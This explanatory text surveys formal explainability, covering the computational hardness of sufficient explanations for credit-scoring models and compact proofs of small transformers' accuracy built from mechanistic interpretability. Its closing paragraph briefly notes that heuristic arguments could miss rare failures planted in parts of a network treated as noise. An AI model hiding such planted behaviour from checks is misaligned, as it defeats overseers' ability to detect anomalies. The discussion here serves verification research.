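We can find a sufficient explanation by starting with all three answers and dropping them one at a time. After each step, we check that every branch the remaining answers allow still ends in "default". If we drop the new job first, the other two answers are still sufficient, and we can't drop either of them. If we drop the missed payment first, we can then drop renting too, because the tree predicts default for everyone with a new job. That leaves the explanation "new job", which is shorter than the applicant's path through the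 tree.

Both results are subset-minimal, meaning that no answer can be dropped from either, but only "new job" is the smallest possible. Dropping unneeded answers one at a time is a fast way to find a subset-minimal explanation for any tree. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, because there may be too many combinations to try.

A probabilistic sufficient explanation only has to preserve the prediction with a stated probability when the other answers are random. If each answer in the example is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the missed payment alone has a 75% chance of preserving the prediction of default. Allowing some failures can shorten an explanation that would otherwise list most of an applicant's answers.

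### Which models are easy to explain

In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed calling a model interpretable if a computer can generate explanations of it efficiently. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. The table summarises the older and newer results. "Fast" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that none exists under standard assumptions.

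| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Ensemble of trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set of answers is sufficient | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | Hard | Fast | Harder still | Harder still |
| Find the fewest answers to change to reverse a decision | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Compute exact SHAP values for independent features | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |

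"Harder still" refers to problems that would probably be intractable even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Finding the smallest sufficient set requires searching through many sets and, for each one, checking that no change to the other answers would alter the prediction.

No kind of model is easiest to explain for every task. With a scorecard, for example, the lender can find the smallest sufficient set by fixing the most important answers first. Suppose five warning signs are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the lender refuses anyone with at least 8 points. For an applicant with all five signs, the two largest are enough for a refusal, because they add up to 9. SHAP values are hard to compute for linear models in general, but Bassan and colleagues show that the computation becomes manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in most scorecards.

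Ensembles are hard to explain even if every tree is tiny. One direct way to check a set of answers is to go through every combination of end points, one per tree, that an applicant could reach. Three trees with eight end points each have 512 combinations, while a hundred such trees have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of the tasks in the table therefore become tractable when the number of trees is small and fixed, and Bassan and colleagues suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Limiting the number of models doesn't work for linear models, because checking a sufficient set is already hard for an ensemble of two.

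A model can be easy for a computer to explain but hard for a person to read. Most of these tasks are computationally easy for a linear model with a million weights, although its smallest sufficient explanation might contain thousands of features.

### From one applicant to all of them

Adding a correct answer to a probabilistic explanation can make it worse, so dropping answers one at a time no longer works reliably. In the earlier example, the tree predicts default with probability 62.5% when no answers are fixed. For an applicant who has a new job but hasn't missed a payment, fixing the correct answer "no missed payment" lowers that probability to 50%. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees.

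Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that the difficulty does not arise for a global explanation, which is a set of features that predicts the model's decisions well on average across all applicants. Its relevance is the probability that the model treats two random applicants alike, given that they have the same answers for those features. In the example, the relevance is 53% with no features, 56% with missed payments and 81% with new jobs. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers relevance, so dropping features one at a time does give a subset-minimal explanation. For decision trees with independent features, this procedure takes polynomial time.

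They prove the same for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the lender measures relevance only on a fixed data set. That condition weakens the result. If no two of the lender's 10,000 applicants have the same income, each income matches only one applicant, so income alone has a relevance of 100%, even if the model ignores it.

In 2021, Blanc, Lange and Tan found another way to avoid the computational hardness, using averages over applicants to justify individual explanations. As Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe it, the method uses a shallow tree that agrees with the black box on most inputs. To explain a decision, the lender follows the applicant's path through the tree and reports the answers along it, so a tree of depth k gives at most k answers.

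Suppose we pick two random applicants on the same path. The tree gives both the same prediction, so the black box can treat them differently only if it disagrees with the tree about at least one of them. If they disagree on 2% of applicants, this happens at most 4% of the time on average. Therefore, at most one applicant in ten can have an explanation that fails at least 40% of the time.

The depth the method needs is polynomial in the black box's average certificate complexity, which is the size of the smallest sufficient explanation, averaged over all inputs. If most decisions have short sufficient explanations, the method can find fairly short ones too. But the guarantee assumes that every combination of answers is equally likely, and it allows bad explanations for some applicants. It is consistent with the hardness results, which concern the best explanation for every possible applicant.

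### Learning a global explanation from a black box

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for the most relevant set of at most k features, using an algorithm that needs only to run the black-box model on applications it makes up. The algorithm assumes that the model gives yes/no decisions, that each feature has at most c possible values, and that the features are independent.

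The method rests on an exact formula. Code the decisions as +1 and −1, and let f_K(x) be the average decision for applicants who share x's answers on a set of features K. Then

relevance of K = (1 + E[f_K(x)²]) / 2.

In the earlier tree, let K contain only the question about new jobs. The average decision is 1 for people with a new job and −½ for everyone else, so its square averages 0.625 and the relevance is 81%, as before.

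Fourier analysis splits the black box into components, one for each combination of features when all features are yes/no. The average square of f_K is the sum of the squared sizes of the components that use only features in K. The squared sizes of all the components add up to 1, so only a limited number can be large. The algorithm searches for the large ones by estimating the total squared size of groups of components and discarding groups with a small total. It then drops features that hardly appear in the large components and tries every set of up to k features from those that remain.

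With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the resulting set is within ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, (ck/ε)ᵏ and ln(1/δ), so with many features it is manageable only if the explanation is short.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take very long to run. For 20 yes/no features, k = 3, ε = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 200 billion runs of the black box. Koriche and Bounia used a hundredth of that number in their experiments, which is still about 2 billion. The lender's 20 questions have only 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so trying them all would take far fewer runs. The guarantee is also weak at this setting, because relevance is never below 50% and the permitted shortfall is 35 points. Reducing the shortfall to 5 points would take about 3,000 times as many runs.

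In practice, the algorithm came much closer to the optimum than its guarantee requires. Koriche and Bounia tested it on small neural networks trained on nine data sets with 8 to 20 features, where they could find the best set by brute force. The algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and was never more than 0.4 points short. A greedy method that adds one feature at a time found it in 211 runs and was at most 1.8 points short. The greedy method took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the data sets with reported times.

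The new algorithm has a clearer advantage when features matter only in combination. Both methods were tested on artificial classifiers whose decision depended on whether the sum of two or more hidden features was odd or even, so no single feature gave the greedy method any information. The greedy method succeeded in 7 of 120 runs, while the new algorithm succeeded in all 120.

For a network trained on German credit data, the best three features were the status of the applicant's checking account, the length of the loan and the amount of savings. Their relevance was 75%, and the best five features reached only 78%, so a lender that published those five would leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained.

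The assumption of independent features can distort the results. On the COMPAS data, the best three features included both "older than 31" and "younger than 25". The algorithm treats these as independent, so it tests the network on impossible cases where both are true. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that their assumption misses the dependencies in real data. They also report that with about 60 features, a run takes several hours and the network's behaviour depends on so many features that the guarantee becomes trivial.

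### Worst-case hardness and real lenders

A hardness theorem shows that no algorithm can solve every case quickly as the problem grows, but a particular lender's problem may still be easy. Finding the smallest sufficient explanation for a decision tree is NP-hard in general, yet with 20 features a computer can find it by checking all 1,048,576 sets of features. For tree ensembles, the study by Bassan, Amir and colleagues points to software that translates the question into logic or integer programming and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Such solvers can be fast on many real problems, but they aren't guaranteed to finish in time on a new one.

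Lenders can also replace a hard problem with an easier one and limit what they lose. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran prove that finding the best explanation of a network's decision remains intractable when the explanation is a linear formula with at most k features. They therefore look for a formula that matches the black box's output exactly for the applicant and as closely as possible for similar, artificially generated applicants. The relevance error of an explanation is the average squared difference between the black box's outputs for this applicant and for others with the same score under the formula. It is at most

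(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ

times the formula's average squared error on all the artificial applicants, where σ controls how closely they resemble the real one.

The bound holds because artificial applicants who share the real applicant's answers on all k features also share the score. They make up a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ of the total, so the average error among applicants with the same score is at most the overall average multiplied by the inverse of that fraction. With five features and σ = 2, where each answer changes with probability 12%, this multiplier is 1.9. If every combination of answers is equally likely, it is 32.

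The easier problem is still NP-hard, but an exact solver found provably optimal formulas within seconds on small and medium data sets. It could not prove optimality on the largest ones, where a faster approximate method still worked well. The two methods' explanations rarely differed in relevance by more than a few hundredths.

Many of the hardness results concern finding the smallest explanation, which an applicant may not need. Dropping unneeded answers one at a time from a tree's explanation almost instantly leaves a sufficient set in which every answer is necessary. Even checking whether a set of answers is sufficient can be intractable for a large network. A lender that promises every applicant a sufficient explanation should therefore choose a model for which it can check sufficiency.

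## Proving a network's accuracy from an account of how it works

The number of possible inputs grows so quickly with their length that nobody can test a network on all of them. Someone who understands how the network computes its answers may be able to check many inputs at once. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain that understanding from a trained network's weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this understanding to prove that a network has at least a certain accuracy.

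### A proof computed from the weights

The proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once, that every network M of the same design satisfies

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M,

where accuracy is the expected share of correct answers over a stated distribution of inputs. Running C on a trained network therefore gives a lower bound on its accuracy. The account of how the network works guides the design of C, but the inequality holds even if the account is wrong. A wrong account just makes the bound too low to be useful.

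Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the program C, and by how close its bound is to the true accuracy. A program that always returns zero is very short but useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it can take too long to be practical. A proof that is both short and tight has to exploit some regularity in the weights, whereas a surrogate only has to match the network's outputs.

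### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and each network was trained on less than 2.5% of them. The networks' average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

Each network has a single attention layer. This layer gives every number in the sequence a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the numbers' contributions to the score of each possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the output. The computation splits into three paths:

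- The QK circuit sets the weights by comparing each number with the last one in the sequence.
- The OV circuit determines what each number contributes to the scores.
- The direct path adds a contribution from the last number alone.

The researchers found that a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, whatever the last number in the sequence is. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 38, the 40 gets about 92% of the weight and the 38 gets nearly all the rest. Each number mainly raises its own score as an answer, so the network outputs 40. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly affect the output.

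### Checking fewer cases

Testing all the sequences takes about 140 trillion operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 20, 30, 50, 10 and any wrong answer. If we ignore the order of the numbers and the direct path, the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score is a fraction of the form

(A + a₂₀ + a₃₀) / (W + w₂₀ + w₃₀),

where w₂₀ and w₃₀ are the weights of 20 and 30 before scaling, a₂₀ and a₃₀ are their weighted contributions, and A and W come from 50 and 10. Replacing the 30 with a second 20 gives (A + 2a₂₀)/(W + 2w₂₀), and replacing the 20 with a second 30 gives (A + 2a₃₀)/(W + 2w₃₀). The original fraction always lies between these two, because adding their numerators and adding their denominators gives the same fraction again. If the network is right about 20, 20, 50, 10 and about 30, 30, 50, 10, it must therefore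 be right about 20, 30, 50, 10. The direct path doesn't affect this argument, because it depends only on the last number, which is 10 in all three sequences.

The proof now needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. It assumes the least favourable order in each case. It takes about four million times fewer operations than testing every sequence and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%.

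Even shorter proofs use the fact that a number well below the largest one gets very little weight. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points. Before weighting, another number can typically add up to 43 points to a wrong answer. If it is one below the largest, its lower weight reduces this to about 13 points, which could still change the answer. If it is four below, only 0.3 points remain. The proof therefore assumes the worst about all distant numbers instead of checking which ones are present. It counts about 7% of sequences as errors because they contain another number too close to the largest.

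The proof also loses accuracy when it adds up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a score is 10y and another is −10y, where y can be anything from 0 to 1. The sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. The researchers reduce this error by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the certified accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

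The table shows average results for five of the 102 proof strategies they tried. Unexplained values are those a proof has to calculate because the account doesn't predict them. Testing every sequence leaves 64 scores unexplained for each of 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ values in total.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained values | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
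| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Worst case for distant numbers | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Same, with simplified attention | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Same, with the cheapest error estimates | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

The last two proofs are no shorter than the third because all three calculate the OV circuit in full, and the researchers found no shortcut for that calculation. Even the 28.3% bound is informative, since a network that always answered 63 would be right only 6.1% of the time.

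The same proofs work for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues applied them to another 604 networks, which find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The proof based on three distinct numbers certified accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, in under two minutes. Testing every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

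These lengths measure only the computation needed to check a proof. For the proofs that rely on numbers being far apart, a simple search for how far apart they must be takes longer than testing the network on every sequence of four numbers, although the researchers expect a better search would be easy to write.

### Why a more faithful account gives a tighter bound

The attention weights come from a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number that receives a weight. According to the researchers' account, the values in every row rise in the same way as the number receiving the weight gets larger. If this were exactly true, a single pattern would generate the whole table. The table comes close to this, since its main pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one.

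The proofs with simplified attention calculate the main pattern exactly and assume that everything else does as much damage as it could. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case assumption pessimal ablation. A more faithful account leaves less unexplained, so the proof has to assume less damage.

They tested this by comparing networks under proofs of the same length. When they estimated the error in one simple way, the certified share of the true accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points for every increase of 100 in the relative strength of the main pattern. That relationship explained 41% of the variation between networks, so the bound is only a rough measure of faithfulness. Comparing proofs of different lengths would be misleading, because proofs that use more understanding of the network are also shorter and usually certify less.

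### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. The researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving four small remainders. In the network they examined most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two entries in the same row by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 changes its entry by about 7, so this error is harmless.

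However, to confirm that the error is so small, the proof has to multiply the remainders together, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Methods that need less computation give much higher limits on the error.

| Method | Limit on the error | Equivalent gap between two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all the remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Combine the largest stretch of each | 43 | 6 |
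| Combine row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Combine the overall size of each | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers only go up to 63, so an error equivalent to a gap of 390 makes the proof useless. Even the method with a limit of 97 lowered this network's certified accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3% when used for attention.

The limits that take little compute to calculate are so high because each has to allow for the errors in one matrix lining up with those in the next in the worst possible way. The errors in the trained network mostly don't line up like this, but the researchers don't know of a short explanation for why. They suspect that networks often have no short, readable explanation for why small errors don't build up. The problem would get worse with depth. If the estimate for each layer were ten times too high, the estimate for six layers could be a million times too high.

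### Networks with an MLP layer

Most transformers also contain MLP layers, in which each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 such neurons. The transformer adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 = 11, and gets all 3,481 pairs right. Earlier researchers had worked out the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but could describe what happens inside it only by running it on every pair.

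Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the exact area is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network uses four values of k, called frequencies, which are multiples of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

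Because the curve's slope is limited, the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how far their total can be from the true area. Calculating this limit doesn't require running the network on any input. The resulting upper bound on the relative error is 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks trained, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies between them. For the 295 with actual errors below 10%, the median upper bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

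These limits do not prove that the network is accurate. At any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 99.4% as much as the right one, so even a small error could make the wrong answer score higher. The network separates them by combining frequencies. The account was also incomplete at first. The formula it implied explained 86% of the variation in the network's scores, while a formula from a different algorithm explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the gap to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, which helps the network when a and b nearly cancel out at the main frequency.

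Clock addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements such as rotations or permutations. In 2024, Wu and colleagues pointed out that two research teams had given contradictory accounts of the same model trained on a group operation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that researchers need criteria for choosing between explanations. They assess four interpretability methods against virtues taken from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and find compact proofs promising because they take many of these virtues into account. Jaburi contributed one of the proofs in the study by Gross and colleagues, so the endorsement is not fully independent.

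Researchers can use compact proofs to compare rival accounts of how a network works. If they turned two accounts into proofs of equal length, the account whose proof guaranteed a higher accuracy would have captured more of what matters for the network's performance. It could still be wrong about details that hardly affect accuracy.

### Scoring explanations by their description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a score that doesn't require a proof of accuracy. They represent a network as a diagram of connected parts. An explanation describes each part in human terms, in enough detail to reconstruct what the part computes to within a chosen tolerance. Its compositional description length is

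L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(dictionary),

where L is a length in bits and the dictionary translates what the parts compute into human terms. They prove that the shortest description of the explanation is no longer than this total. The reason is simple: anyone who has the wiring, the parts and the dictionary can reconstruct the explanation.

A linear classifier that uses 64 features to identify an animal and its colour illustrates the first two terms. If each weight takes 8 bits and each part or connection takes 16, the classifier takes 2,096 bits as a single block. Splitting it into three parts reduces this to 1,824 bits, and then removing an unnecessary connection between the animal and colour calculations reduces it to 1,744.

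A shorter description can hide steps that the network performs. Merging the two linear steps of the animal calculation in this example would reduce the total to 1,136 bits without changing any output, but the explanation would no longer show the intermediate step. The strict version of the framework rules this out by requiring every original part to keep its function. The relaxed version that Gauderis and colleagues suggest for practical use would allow the merger because it compares only overall behaviour.

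The dictionary's length is hard to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues show from the definition that shortening the other two terms improves the total only if the dictionary doesn't grow by more than the saving. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts people find easier to understand. If the code ranks networks in the same order as the dictionary's length does, compression always improves the score, but they report no experiments on whether anyone can design such a code.

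The theorem does not cover accuracy, but an Occam bound could use the bits for the wiring and parts if the code is fixed before training. With 10,000 training examples, the margin would be 24.6 percentage points for the 1,744-bit version and 27.0 for the 2,096-bit one.

### Proofs and samples

A compact proof applies to one fixed network. It requires a stated distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the correct answer to each one. Unlike a generalisation bound, it requires no sample and has no chance of failure, apart from the computer's rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work.

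A lender has no rule for who will repay, so it couldn't prove in this way that its network predicts defaults well. It could prove other facts, such as how often the network agrees with a published decision tree over a stated distribution of applications.

When the distribution and the correct answers are both known, random testing often gives a better bound. For sequences of 20 numbers, the networks' average accuracy is about 99.5%. Testing such a network on 10,000 random sequences would certify about 98% with 95% confidence, while the proof certifies 88.4%. But unlike a random sample, the proof can identify whole groups of sequences on which the network never errs. The network will be right about every future input from those groups, however often each one occurs.

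If the source of the inputs is unknown, they may all come from the groups that the proof doesn't cover, and then the proof guarantees nothing about the network's accuracy on them. Gross and colleagues suggest stating a distribution broad enough to include any input that might occur. But a network can have high average accuracy over a broad distribution and still make many errors on the inputs that turn out to be common.

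### Larger networks and heuristic arguments

These proofs cover one-layer networks that perform toy tasks. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can work for larger models. They see the method mainly as a measure of how well researchers understand a network, and argue that difficulties in writing proofs are difficulties in understanding. That argument is only partly convincing, because the researchers could explain how their networks find the largest number and show by experiment that the rest of the network hardly mattered. They still couldn't prove, without a lot of computation, that the small errors don't build up.

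A worst-case proof may therefore be too strict a requirement. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing it to a heuristic argument about what typically happens, and cite a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on the presumption of independence. Such an argument would assume that the unexplained parts of a network are independent unless there is evidence otherwise.

The four remainders from the attention table show how much this could help. When the researchers replaced the remainders' entries with random values, the largest error averaged 1.31. That is about 30% below the true figure of 1.85, but much closer to it than the guaranteed limits of 43 or more. However, the true figure is about four standard deviations above the random average, which suggests that the remainders contained some structure that a presumption of independence would miss.

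A heuristic argument doesn't limit how far off its estimate can be, and an estimate that is too low makes a network look safer than it is. Such an argument may be good enough for deciding which parts of a network need more study, but it is much weaker protection against rare failures, especially if someone has planted them in the parts that the argument treats as noise. Yip and colleagues warn that leaving MLP layers unexplained makes it harder to detect anomalous behaviour or give strong guarantees.
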